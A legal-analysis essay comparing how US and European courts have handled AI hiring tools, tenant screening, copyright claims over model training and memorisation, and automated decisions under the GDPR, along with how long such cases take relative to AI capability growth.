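The trial judge ruled that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to CoreLogic. In *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit disagreed, holding that the Act excludes no type of defendant, so a screening company can be liable. Arroyo still lost because she had not shown that CoreLogic was the proximate, or direct, cause of the refusal. WinnResidential had chosen which offences counted, how far back to look, which of its staff could see the details, and whether to reject the applicant. The refusal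 was therefore more than one step removed from anything CoreLogic did.

WinnResidential, however, had hidden the full reports from its on-site staff, and the agent who turned Mikhail away saw only that a record existed. When Arroyo complained to a state commission, WinnResidential answered that it did not know the details of such findings because it trusted CoreLogic's reports. The court attributed this lack of knowledge to WinnResidential's own choices.

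*SafeRent* came out differently at an earlier stage of the litigation, although the defendant was the same company under a newer name. Much of the difference in outcome is explained by the products. CrimSAFE filtered records by rules the landlord had set, while the tenants in *SafeRent* challenged a score that the vendor calculated with its own undisclosed formula. In the settlement, the company agreed not to score voucher holders for five years unless outside experts validate the method.

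The Second Circuit's reasoning could mean that CoreLogic won because the landlord set the criteria, in which case a vendor that supplies its own criteria can still be liable. It could also mean, more broadly, that a vendor is never the direct cause when a customer makes the final decision. The narrower reading fits the opinion better, because the court went through the landlord's choices one by one and was reviewing a trial judge's findings of fact. In 2023, the EU's highest court took a view of credit scores that was less favorable to vendors.

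### Is a developer the agent of an employer who wrote the prompt?

All five cases concerned software that somebody had built or set up for one kind of decision. A judge who applies them to ChatGPT or Claude will have to extend them, and the result is likely to depend on what the employer asked for:

| How the employer uses the model | Closest example | Is the developer an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| It tells a general assistant to remove everyone without a nursing licence | Lin's spreadsheet; CrimSAFE | Unlikely, because the employer chose the criterion |
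| It tells a general assistant to rank applicants by how well they suit the job | Workday's skills match | Arguable, because the model works out what "suit" means |
| It buys a hiring product that another company built on the model | Workday | The product's seller probably is, but the developer much less clearly |
| It buys a hiring product from the developer | Workday | Probably |

The second row is the difficult one. Lin looked at the function the employer had handed over, and a model that ranks applicants by suitability performs the same function as Workday's tools, not that of a spreadsheet. Before the 2024 ruling, she asked the parties in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions* (2024) whether Workday's tools took an active part in decisions or were "simply automating criteria preset by employers". A model given only a short prompt has few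 preset criteria to automate.

The developer can reply that an agent normally agrees to act for somebody. Workday offers to screen applicants and knows that its customers accept the offer. A company that sells access to a general assistant may not know that a particular customer is hiring anyone. It may even have forbidden this use. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025, for example, bars customers from automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review. I expect many judges to accept this distinction unless the developer advertised its model for recruitment.

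One of Lin's reasons for the agent theory is also weaker for general models. She worried that a vendor could secretly design its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not know, so they could not be liable for intentional discrimination, and without the agent theory nobody would be. This gap is smaller in a disparate-impact suit, because the employer is liable for the effect of its practice even if it did not know of it. An applicant whom a chatbot ranked last can sue the employer under *Griggs* without any new theory.

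But the worked example shows why that may not be enough. If the applicants are spread over ten employers, or ten thousand, each employer may have too few of them to prove anything. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that, according to court filings in *Mobley*, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through Workday's software. A plaintiff who can sue the supplier can use that scale as evidence.

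Human review, which developers often require, also protects applicants less than it seems to. Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between job candidates with help from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI's recommendations favoured one race, participants followed them up to 90% of the time. On the broad reading of *CoreLogic*, even a nominal human choice would shield the developer. But the court accepted that another party's decision does not break the chain of causation if that party is a "mere conduit". To use this exception, a plaintiff would need evidence that the employer hardly ever departed from the model's ranking.

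### What experiments on language models have found

Researchers usually test for bias by giving a model the same résumé under different names. The results do not all point the same way:

- Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three open models that match documents by meaning, using more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of tests, and women's names in only 11.1%.
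- Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had five chatbot models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 invented résumés. The models gave women higher scores than men with the same qualifications and gave Black men lower ones. At a typical cut-off, this changed a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.
- Adam Karvonen and a co-author (2025) added realistic details to the prompt, such as a company's description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10%. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Telling the models not to discriminate had worked with simple prompts but did not reliably work with realistic ones.

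A three-point gap would be hard to prove against one employer. If 40% of one group and 37% of another pass, the ratio is 0.93, well above the four-fifths threshold, and an employer would need about 2,100 applicants from each group before the gap reached two standard deviations. A 12-point gap is as large as the one in the worked example. In Karvonen's experiment, the people with a claim would be white or male. They could sue too, since the Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio* (2025) that majority-group plaintiffs do not face a higher burden under Title VII.

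These experiments measure only part of what disparate-impact law covers. They compare résumés that are identical apart from the name, so they cannot detect a model that ignores names but marks down long gaps in employment, which are more common among people who have been ill or raised children. One of the claims Lin allowed in June 2026 is of this kind. The plaintiff, who has had cancer, alleges that Workday's tools treat medical leave as a sign of poor health. An expert would need real applicants' résumés to test that claim.

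### One practice, or thousands?

An applicant who sues an employer can usually identify the practice being challenged, which is the prompt, model and cut-off the employer used. If nobody can separate their effects, Title VII allows the court to treat the whole process as one practice. The employer may then have trouble showing that the process is job-related. Employers normally do this with a study linking a test's criteria to performance at work, but an employer that asked a chatbot for "the best ten" has no list of criteria to study.

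The third step is also easier for applicants than it was with older software. They can rerun the prompt without names, with different instructions or on another model, and see whether the gap shrinks. Karvonen and his co-author reduced the gap to below 2.5 points by editing how the models internally represent race and sex, with little loss of general ability. Employers who only rent a model usually can't make that kind of edit, though its developer can.

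In a suit against the developer, the first step is much harder. Workday also argued that its tools differed between customers, and Lin answered in 2024 that Mobley had plausibly alleged a common component. Mobley's evidence was that employers in many industries had rejected him. A developer will say that a general model has no such component, because every employer writes its own prompt. It can cite *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), in which the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together because local managers had made the decisions at their own discretion. Plaintiffs can cite the same case, because the Court also said that a biased test given to every applicant would be a common practice. Lin quoted that passage in 2025.

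Whether a general model is more like the test or the managers is partly an empirical question. Karvonen's results help plaintiffs, because the bias ran in the same direction for every model and realistic prompt in the experiment. But Wilson and Caliskan had found the opposite racial bias in other models a year earlier. A plaintiff might therefore prove a common tendency in one version of a model but not in the next. The collective in *Mobley* covers applications since September 2020, and in that time a developer will have sold many versions. Plaintiffs would probably have to divide their claim by version, which would make each group smaller and any disparity within it harder to prove.

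Pooled figures can also hide discrimination. Sellers describes research at Stanford in which a hiring tool passed a bias audit overall while systematically screening out Black applicants. A developer that publishes only a reassuring average has not shown that its model is fair in a particular job or with a particular prompt.

### Which records survive?

To prove any of this, an applicant needs to know who applied, what the prompt was, which version of the model was used, what it answered and what the employer did next. A hiring platform keeps much of this information in one place. If a manager pastes fifty résumés into a chatbot, the employer may keep the applications and the developer may keep the prompt and answer for a few weeks, but there may be no record linking the applications to the chat.

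Federal rules require employers to keep hiring records for only one year, unless somebody files a charge first. Few applicants will file one in time, because they don't know a model was involved. Claims Journal mentions this lack of awareness as one likely reason there have been so few suits over hiring software. Courts can order a company to preserve its logs, as a judge did with OpenAI in the New York copyright litigation in 2025, but only once a case has begun. An expert can try to reconstruct a lost answer by running the prompt again, if the developer still offers the old version of the model. Since the answers vary, the expert would have to run it many times and report how often the applicant passes.

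The developer's own tests would be the best substitute, but plaintiffs may not get them. In June 2026 Workday was allowed to withhold its bias-testing data from the *Mobley* plaintiffs because attorney-client privilege covered it, Law360 reports. The court did order Workday to hand over documents it had prepared for federal agencies that monitor workforce composition, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. If other judges follow the ruling on privilege, developers will have a reason to test their models through their lawyers.

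Advocacy groups could once have helped investigate the software, but in *CoreLogic* the Second Circuit also held that the Connecticut Fair Housing Center had no right to sue, because an organisation cannot create an injury by spending money to investigate a company. That leaves the investigation to individual applicants, who know the least about how the software works.

### The federal retreat, and what is left

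Until 2025 the federal government supported plaintiffs in these cases. The EEOC filed a brief backing Mobley's theory that the statutes cover Workday. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* urged the Second Circuit to set aside CoreLogic's victory at trial. Law360 (2023) reported the government's view that a screening company does not escape the Fair Housing Act just because the landlord makes the decision. The court eventually agreed with that view but did not reach the result the government wanted.

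In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop prioritising disparate-impact enforcement. The EEOC told its staff to close pending disparate-impact charges by the end of September. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money, and a month later the housing department proposed removing the regulation that sets out the three steps for housing claims. These changes do not affect cases like *iTutorGroup*, because those cases concern intentional discrimination.

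The president cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII. They must first file a charge with the EEOC, but they can sue after the agency closes it. Housing claims are less secure because they depend on the Supreme Court's reading of the Fair Housing Act in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a 5–4 decision. Private plaintiffs mainly lose the EEOC's investigations. The agency can demand an employer's records before anyone sues, which matters a great deal when applicants can't tell whether software rejected them.

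Some states have moved in the other direction. Since October 2025, California's regulations have required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. They define an agent as someone who performs an employer's traditional functions on its behalf, including through such a system, which is close to Lin's theory. They also exempt ordinary spreadsheets and word processors, much as she did. Illinois has made employers liable since January 2026 if their use of AI has a discriminatory effect, and its definition of AI expressly includes generative AI. An applicant in Chicago can therefore sue an employer that used a chatbot without needing a judge to extend an older ruling. The Illinois law contains no such provision for the chatbot's developer, and in California a court would still have to decide whether a company that only sells access to a model is acting on the employer's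 behalf.

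## How have courts outside the United States handled the same step?

Most of continental Europe has civil-law systems, in which a judge starts from a statute and uses earlier judgments mainly to interpret it. German or Hungarian judges therefore often ask whether a rule written with simpler software in mind covers a chatbot, rather than whether an old ruling on a search engine does.

Many of these rules come from the European Union. A national judge who is unsure what an EU rule means can pause the case and ask the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Court interprets the rule, and the national judge decides the dispute. The Court's answer also binds other national courts that face a similar problem, according to its press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). American trial judges cannot put questions to the Supreme Court in this way.

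### The text and data mining exceptions

EU copyright law has a list of specific exceptions rather than a general defence like fair use. A 2019 directive added two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations.

- Article 3 lets research organisations, libraries and museums copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Copyright owners cannot opt out.
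- Article 4 lets anyone, including a company, copy lawfully accessible works for mining. Owners can opt out, and for works online they normally have to do so in a form that software can read.

A typical text miner in 2019 was a researcher looking for patterns in thousands of medical papers. Training a language model also involves finding patterns in text, but it produces a model that can write text of its own.

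The first German case, *Kneschke v. LAION*, concerned a dataset of links to almost six billion online images, with their descriptions. LAION, a non-profit, published the dataset, and developers used it to train image generators. LAION's software downloaded each picture to check that the description matched. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued over one of his pictures. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court applied the research exception and left open whether the commercial one would apply, according to the law firm REVERA.

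Hamburg's appeals court also ruled for LAION in December 2025. It held that the commercial exception applied as well, because the stock-photo website had prohibited automated downloads in ordinary English and Kneschke had not shown that software could act on such a notice in 2021. His case is now before Germany's highest civil court. Comparing a picture with its caption is close to what the drafters meant by mining, so neither Hamburg court had to read the exception much more broadly than they intended.

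### GEMA v. OpenAI and GEMA v. Suno

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. The models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, according to Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law*. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. The models reproduced them in response to very simple prompts, such as a request for a song's refrain, and the Munich Regional Court thought the texts were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. It ruled in November 2025 that the lyrics were fixed in the models' parameters, as the legal publisher Conventus Law explains. GEMA did not have to show where in the models the lyrics were.

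EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", so the court in GEMA's case against OpenAI could treat the model itself as a copy. The court held that the mining exception lets a developer make the copies it needs to analyse a text, but does not cover a text that the model has memorised. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) disagrees with commentators who read the judgment as a ban on training, because the court allowed training that doesn't lead to memorisation. OpenAI appealed in December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026).

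On 31 July 2026 the same judges extended their reasoning from text to music. Suno sells a program that turns a short prompt into a song, and GEMA sued over six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno argued that its model could not hold even 1% of the training data. Conventus Law reports that the court found this irrelevant because GEMA claimed only that the model had stored six songs. The court also relaxed its standard. In the OpenAI case it had described the lyrics as taken over completely, but because an audio model discards detail, the court now required only that the model keep part of the content itself.

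GEMA gave Suno's program the lyrics, the title and a style, but nothing about the melody. The program still produced the original melody. Since the same words can fit many tunes, the court concluded that the melody came from the model.

GEMA had repeated some prompts up to 176 times, and Suno said GEMA had provoked the results. Running a prompt 176 times makes a chance match at most 176 times as likely, which matters for a four-note phrase but hardly for a whole melody. The repetitions suggest, though, that ordinary users would seldom get the song. That could matter more in the United States, where Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to find a copy inside a model only if it is easy to extract.

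The Munich court added that if current technology cannot prevent memorisation, the mining exception does not cover training on protected works at all. Large language models are known to memorise some famous books, so this could make the exception nearly useless to their developers.

Suno had trained its model in the United States, and the court applied US law to that part of the case. It rejected fair use, distinguishing *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, the two California rulings in favour of AI training, because the models in those cases had not reproduced the authors' books in their output. Suno can appeal, and it is unclear whether an American court would enforce the judgment.

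### Getty Images v. Stability AI

A week before the OpenAI ruling in Munich, a London judge reached the opposite result on an image generator. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, originally for copying millions of photographs to train it. Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case* reports that Getty dropped that claim at the end of the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom.

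In *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), the remaining copyright claim depended on a 1988 statute that forbids importing or distributing an article that is an "infringing copy". Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court of England and Wales had to apply those words to a file of model parameters. She accepted that an article can be intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*), but held that a model which has never stored or reproduced a copyright work is not a copy of it.

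Because England is a common-law country, Smith also had to address *Sony v. Ball* (2004), in which a judge had ruled that a memory chip in a games console is an infringing copy while it holds a pirated game. The ruling helped Getty by showing that an object can be an infringing copy temporarily. Smith distinguished the case because the chip had at some point contained the game, while the model had never contained the photographs.

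The English and Munich rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the two courts had different facts. GEMA proved that OpenAI's models could recite the lyrics. Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion stored its pictures. As Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that making the model would have been an infringement if done in the United Kingdom. An English claimant who could prove memorisation would have a much better case than Getty had.

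The courts held the developers responsible for the output at issue. Smith found limited trade mark infringement because some of Stable Diffusion's pictures contained Getty's watermark. She held Stability responsible, rather than the user who typed the prompt, because the company controlled the training data, according to Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI*. The Munich court likewise held Suno responsible for songs its program produced from simple, open-ended prompts. The court left developers more room to blame a user who steers the model towards a particular work. Anthropic makes a similar argument in California about prompts for song lyrics.

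Smith allowed Getty to appeal, writing in the High Court of England and Wales' *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) that this was a question "on which the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. No judgment had been reported by early December. The appeal cannot settle whether training in the United Kingdom is lawful, because Getty dropped that claim.

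### Like Company v. Google

The Court of Justice's first case on generative AI began with a 2023 report on a Hungarian news website that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Somebody later asked Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, to summarise the article. The answer described a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, and said that critics feared for the environment. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that none of these details were in the article.

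The website's owner, Like Company, sued Google under a separate right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over the online use of their articles. The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice whether training on the articles infringes this right, whether the mining exception allows the training, and whether Gemini's answers infringe.

In many cases, one of the Court's advocates general first gives an opinion, which the judges are free to reject. Maciej Szpunar gave his on 3 November 2026. He advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on these articles and because training is not an "online use" of them. He added that, if the judges decide to answer anyway, the mining exception generally permits training.

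Szpunar's advice on the answers is narrower. The right protects how an article tells its story, and everyone may repeat the facts. A chatbot that retrieves an article can infringe in two situations:

- It got the article unlawfully, for example by circumventing a paywall.
- Its answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

The provider is responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it. Like Company will probably lose on its own example under this test, because the website had no paywall and Gemini invented much of the answer.

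Szpunar's second situation resembles the American inquiry into market harm, but requires recognisable copying as well as substitution. That would exclude market dilution, the theory that machine-written books can harm authors without copying their words. The copying requirement also fits the Court of Justice's treatment of a narrow tool in *Infopaq* (2009). A Danish company's software scanned newspapers and printed each search term with five words on either side. The Court held that these eleven words could be a reproduction if they expressed the author's own creativity.

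*The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) counts 34 assumptions about markets in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central one is that publishers can bargain with companies like Google, but no competition authority has found that they can. The objection is serious because an opt-out is of little use to a website that depends on Google for its readers.

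| Case | Words the court had to apply | Result | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kneschke v. LAION* | "Text and data mining" | LAION won twice | Before Germany's highest civil court |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* | "Reproduction" | GEMA won | OpenAI has appealed |
| *GEMA v. Suno* | "Reproduction" | GEMA won | Open to appeal |
| *Getty v. Stability AI* | "Infringing copy" | Stability won on copyright | Awaiting the Court of Appeal |
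| *Like Company v. Google* | "Online use", "reproduction" | Opinion only | Awaiting judgment |

### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives lenders a score predicting whether a person will repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret.

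Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. A company may make them only if the person explicitly consents, a contract requires it, or a law authorises it. If the company relies on consent or a contract, the person can still demand human review. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions because it only supplied a score, which the lender then used to decide.

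In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that SCHUFA's credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had reported that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice worried that counting only the lender's action as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the lender could not explain it without knowing the formula.

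American tenants face a similar gap after *CoreLogic*, because the property manager's own choices shielded the screening company from liability. Under *SCHUFA*, a human's final say makes little legal difference if the human nearly always follows the software. The legal questions differ, though, because *CoreLogic* was about who caused a discriminatory refusal, while Article 22 applies whether or not anyone discriminated.

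### A bank that follows a general model

If a bank in Vienna asked a general-purpose assistant to rate each loan applicant from 1 to 10 based on their application, the rating could be a decision under the GDPR, just as SCHUFA's score was. The GDPR covers any automated evaluation of someone's finances or performance at work, whether or not the developer built the software for that purpose.

Much would depend on how often the loan officers refuse applicants the model rates poorly. If the model rates 300 applicants below 5 and the officers refuse 291 of them (97%), the case looks like *SCHUFA*. If they refuse 180 (60%), they are probably deciding many cases themselves. The Court set no threshold. An employer that requires a manager to approve each ranking would face the same test, and the experiment by Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues suggests that people often follow an AI's recommendations.

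A claim against the developer is weaker. Most GDPR duties fall on the "controller", who decides why and how to process personal data. SCHUFA was a controller because it chose to score people and designed the formula. A developer that only processes applications on the bank's instructions normally is not a controller, so Article 22 would bind only the bank. A developer that sells a finished credit-rating product with its own criteria looks much more like SCHUFA. Judge Lin drew a similar distinction in *Mobley* between Workday's screening tools and a spreadsheet.

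But this brings back the gap that worried the Court. The bank can disclose its prompt but probably cannot explain why the model rated somebody 4 and not 7. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the Court held that people are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula is not enough. A bank that cannot give this account for a general model may have to stop relying on the model. Judges could instead treat developers as controllers, though the reasoning in *SCHUFA* supports this better than the GDPR's definition of a controller does.

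### Did the type of system matter?

The Munich judges asked whether the model had kept the work, Smith asked whether the model in her case had ever contained a copy, and the Court of Justice asked how lenders used a score. None of these courts made the result depend on whether a system was generative or general-purpose. The Third Circuit, by contrast, specified in *Ross* that the search engine was not generative.

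The written rules probably account for much of this difference. "Reproduction" and "decision" describe events, whatever machine is involved. The Munich court also relied on the Court of Justice's usual technology-neutral reading of copyright law. A neutral rule still has to be applied to the facts, and memorisation is easier to prove against a model that can recite a song than against one that only sorts songs.

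### Does one high court settle more, or sooner?

A judgment in *Like Company* will bind courts in all 27 EU countries, while *Ross* binds only federal judges in the Third Circuit. A binding answer can also come sooner in the EU, because a national judge can refer questions to the Court of Justice before deciding the case. The Court answered in *SCHUFA* about 26 months after the German court's referral. It received the Hungarian court's questions in *Like Company* in April 2025, and the law firm Hannes Snellman expects an answer in 2027. In *Ross*, Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and the appellate ruling came in September 2026.

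American district judges ruled even sooner, issuing both California decisions on training in June 2025. Those decisions bind only the parties, but they gave lawyers two reasoned answers to compare when the Court of Justice had only just received its questions.

A single high court can settle less than lawyers hope. If the Court of Justice follows Advocate General Szpunar, it will not rule on training at all. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* had called the link between training and the facts of the case "spurious at best". National courts can also decline to refer questions to the Court of Justice. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the Munich judges in *GEMA v. OpenAI* saw no need for a referral because they thought EU law was clear. Until the Court of Justice rules on memorisation, Europe, like the United States, has scattered trial rulings.

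Mistakes by the Court of Justice are also serious, because a bad interpretation applies throughout the EU until the Court changes its mind or the EU amends the law. Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, urged the Court to be cautious in *Like Company* for this kind of reason. An early answer worked well in *SCHUFA*, where the meaning of "decision" did not depend on how the formula worked. Whether a model contains a copy of a song depends heavily on technical evidence, so it may be better for several trial courts to examine different models first.

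## How long does a ruling take, and how much do the systems change meanwhile?

American trial courts have answered some questions about AI within a year of the complaint, but their rulings don't bind other judges. Of the seven suits compared here, only *Ross* is known to have produced an appellate ruling, and that took more than six years.

### Seven cases and their dates

The table shows when each suit began and when a judge first ruled on the issue that made the suit important, such as fair use in the copyright suits. The brackets show a leading public language model at each date, although two or three companies often had models that were about equally good.

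| Case | Filed | First ruling on the main issue | Months | Appellate ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ross* | May 2020 (GPT-2) | September 2023 (GPT-4) | 40 | September 2026 (Claude Fable 5), after 76 months |
| *Benavides* | April 2021 (GPT-3) | June 2025 (o3) | 50 | None known |
| *Mobley* | February 2023 (GPT-3.5) | July 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 17 | None |
| *Kadrey* | July 2023 (GPT-4) | June 2025 (o3) | 23 | None |
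| OpenAI copyright litigation | September 2023 (GPT-4) | None yet on fair use (Claude Fable 5.2) | More than 38 | None |
| *Bartz* | August 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | June 2025 (o3) | 10 | None; settled |
| *Garcia* | October 2024 (o1-preview) | May 2025 (o3) | 7 | None; settled |

ROSS closed its search engine in January 2021, less than a year after Thomson Reuters sued. The first US appellate decision on AI training and fair use therefore concerns a product that went offline almost two years before ChatGPT appeared.

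The rulings in *Garcia* and *Bartz* came quickly for different reasons. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway was deciding motions to dismiss, so nobody had to gather evidence first. Judge Alsup had evidence in *Bartz*, but he ruled on fair use before deciding whether the three authors could represent anyone else.

The OpenAI litigation has been much slower. The Authors Guild sued in September 2023 and The New York Times that December, but the parties did not ask Judge Stein to rule without a trial until September 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). OpenAI had already removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025.

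*Mobley* is also far from a ruling on whether Workday's software discriminates. Workday has asked Judge Lin to stop applicants from suing as a group, and Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that she will hear arguments on that request on 9 March 2027. That is four years after Derek Mobley sued.

### How long federal cases usually take

Federal civil cases that went to trial in the year to June 2026 took a median of 33.7 months from filing to trial, up from 28.3 months five years earlier, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*. In the district that includes Manhattan, where Stein sits, the median is now 38.4 months.

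The same profile gives a median of only 6.9 months from filing to the end of the case for all civil cases. This is a poor guide to AI litigation because it includes suits that the parties dropped or settled soon after filing. The median is also unstable. It was 22.5 months a year earlier, probably because the courts had closed a large batch of old cases.

Very few suits reach a trial. U.S. Courts' *Table C-5* counts 355,243 civil cases that ended in the year to September 2025, of which 1,462, or about one in 243, ended during or after a trial.

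U.S. Courts' *Table B-4A* gives a median of 11.5 months from the notice of appeal to the final decision in ordinary civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions. Measured from the original complaint, the median is 30.4 months. That wait is shorter than the usual wait for a trial because most appeals follow a dismissal or a summary judgment. Times also vary by circuit. In the year to June 2026, the median for appeals of all kinds was 15.9 months in the Second Circuit, 11.5 in the Ninth and 9.3 in the Third, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary*.

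The Third Circuit decided *Ross* about 15 months after agreeing to hear the appeal. According to the docket in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, the two companies exchanged their main briefs between September and December 2025, and outsiders filed another 22 briefs. The judges heard argument almost six months later and issued their opinion within four months of the hearing.

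### A suit filed in December 2026

Suppose somebody sues an AI developer on 5 December 2026, and both the trial and the appeal take the median time. The trial comes 33.7 months later, in late September 2029. The appellate decision follows 11.5 months after that, in September 2030.

To estimate how far AI will have moved by then, one can use the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI merges the results of many tests of AI models into one score. Epoch reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If that continues, the rise during the lawsuit will be:

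14 × (33.7 + 11.5) ÷ 12 ≈ 53 points

The same rate gives an increase of about 30 points over the 26 months from September 2024 to November 2026. So, on this scale, the best models would improve nearly twice as much between today and the appellate ruling as they did between September 2024 and today.

Other routes give different dates:

| Route | Months to the appellate ruling | Date | Rise in the best score |
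|---|---|---|---|
| Median civil appeal, usually without a trial | 30.4 | June 2029 | 35 points |
| National medians for a trial and then an appeal | 45.2 | September 2030 | 53 points |
| Trial in Delaware, then the Third Circuit | 51.6 | March 2031 | 60 points |
| Trial in Manhattan, then the Second Circuit | 54.3 | June 2031 | 63 points |

These are rough estimates. Adding two medians does not give the median for the whole process, and Delaware's figure comes from only 37 trials. The estimates also leave out motions after the trial, which took six months in *Benavides*, and any rehearing or Supreme Court review. AI cases may also be slower than average, as the plaintiffs in *Benavides* waited more than four years for a trial. The trend in the index is the least certain assumption, but even at half the assumed rate, the best score would rise 26 points before the appellate ruling in the main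 example.

### What a capability score leaves out

The index measures how well models do on difficult tests. A judge may need to know whether a model recites song lyrics, flatters a lonely teenager or ranks older applicants lower, and these behaviors don't necessarily change along with the score. For example, OpenAI's parental controls are directly relevant to a design-defect claim but would not affect the index.

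Companies also sell products that do not use the best available model. Workday says two different companies built the three hiring features in dispute and trained them on different data. A record score for a new Claude or GPT model gives no information about whether those features treat applicants fairly.

The answers to some legal questions depend heavily on what a model can do. A claim of market dilution, for example, depends on whether people want to read machine-written books. A developer also has a harder time calling a misuse unforeseeable if its own tests showed that the model could do the harmful act.

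### Evidence about old versions

The parties usually stop gathering evidence months before a trial and generally cannot add any on appeal, so the evidence describes the version of the system available when they stopped, or an earlier one. If the ruling becomes a precedent, later judges apply it to versions the first court knew nothing about.

A plaintiff can ask to add newer versions of the system to the case, but this means more documents, more expert reports and a later ruling. Plaintiffs may therefore have to choose between an early ruling and one that covers the newer versions.

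The plaintiffs in *Mobley* want to represent people who applied to hundreds of employers over six years. Workday replies that each customer turns on and configures the features separately, and that for most of the 15,000 or more people who have joined the age claim, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery did not include it. Lin has not ruled on any of this. If she accepts the argument about configuration, plaintiffs will find it even harder to sue over a general-purpose model, whose developer changes it often and whose customers write their own prompts.

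New versions also limit how far one plaintiff can benefit from another's victory. Since *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), a federal court may stop a defendant from relitigating an issue it has already lost to another party. If a jury finds one version of ChatGPT defective, another person harmed by that version may not have to prove the defect again, but a person harmed by its successor probably would have to prove a defect in that version, because the issue is no longer identical.

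### Would a newer version have changed the result?

*Kadrey* is the most likely of the seven to have come out differently with a newer model. The record had no evidence of market harm, and Judge Chhabria's ruling covered only thirteen authors' books, as PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) points out. The Llama models in that case wrote much worse than current models do. Authors who sue over a model that can write a saleable novel will have evidence that those thirteen lacked, but they will still have to show that readers bought the model's novels instead of theirs.

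The verdict in *Benavides* might also have been different for a later car. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings for drivers who stop paying attention while using Autopilot. A jury might have thought those warnings sufficient, but drivers could still use Autopilot on ordinary roads, which the plaintiffs had also complained about.

In November 2025, after Conway's ruling in *Garcia*, Character Technologies barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. A parent who sued over the current app could not complain that age restrictions were missing, and would have to show that the new ones fail.

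A better model would not have helped the companies in *Ross* or *Bartz*, because they lost over how they had obtained and used particular texts. ROSS used Westlaw's headnotes to build a rival to Westlaw, and Anthropic kept a library of pirated books. Anthropic could avoid that problem by buying its books, without making Claude any more capable. It is too early to say whether a better model would help the defendants in *Mobley* and the OpenAI litigation. In *Mobley*, a fairer screening system would mainly reduce the number of future victims, since applicants whom the old one wrongly screened out would still have their claims.

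### When the parties settle

Anthropic agreed to settle *Bartz* for $1.5 billion before any appeals court could review Alsup's ruling, and a judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. According to AP (2026), it covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each.

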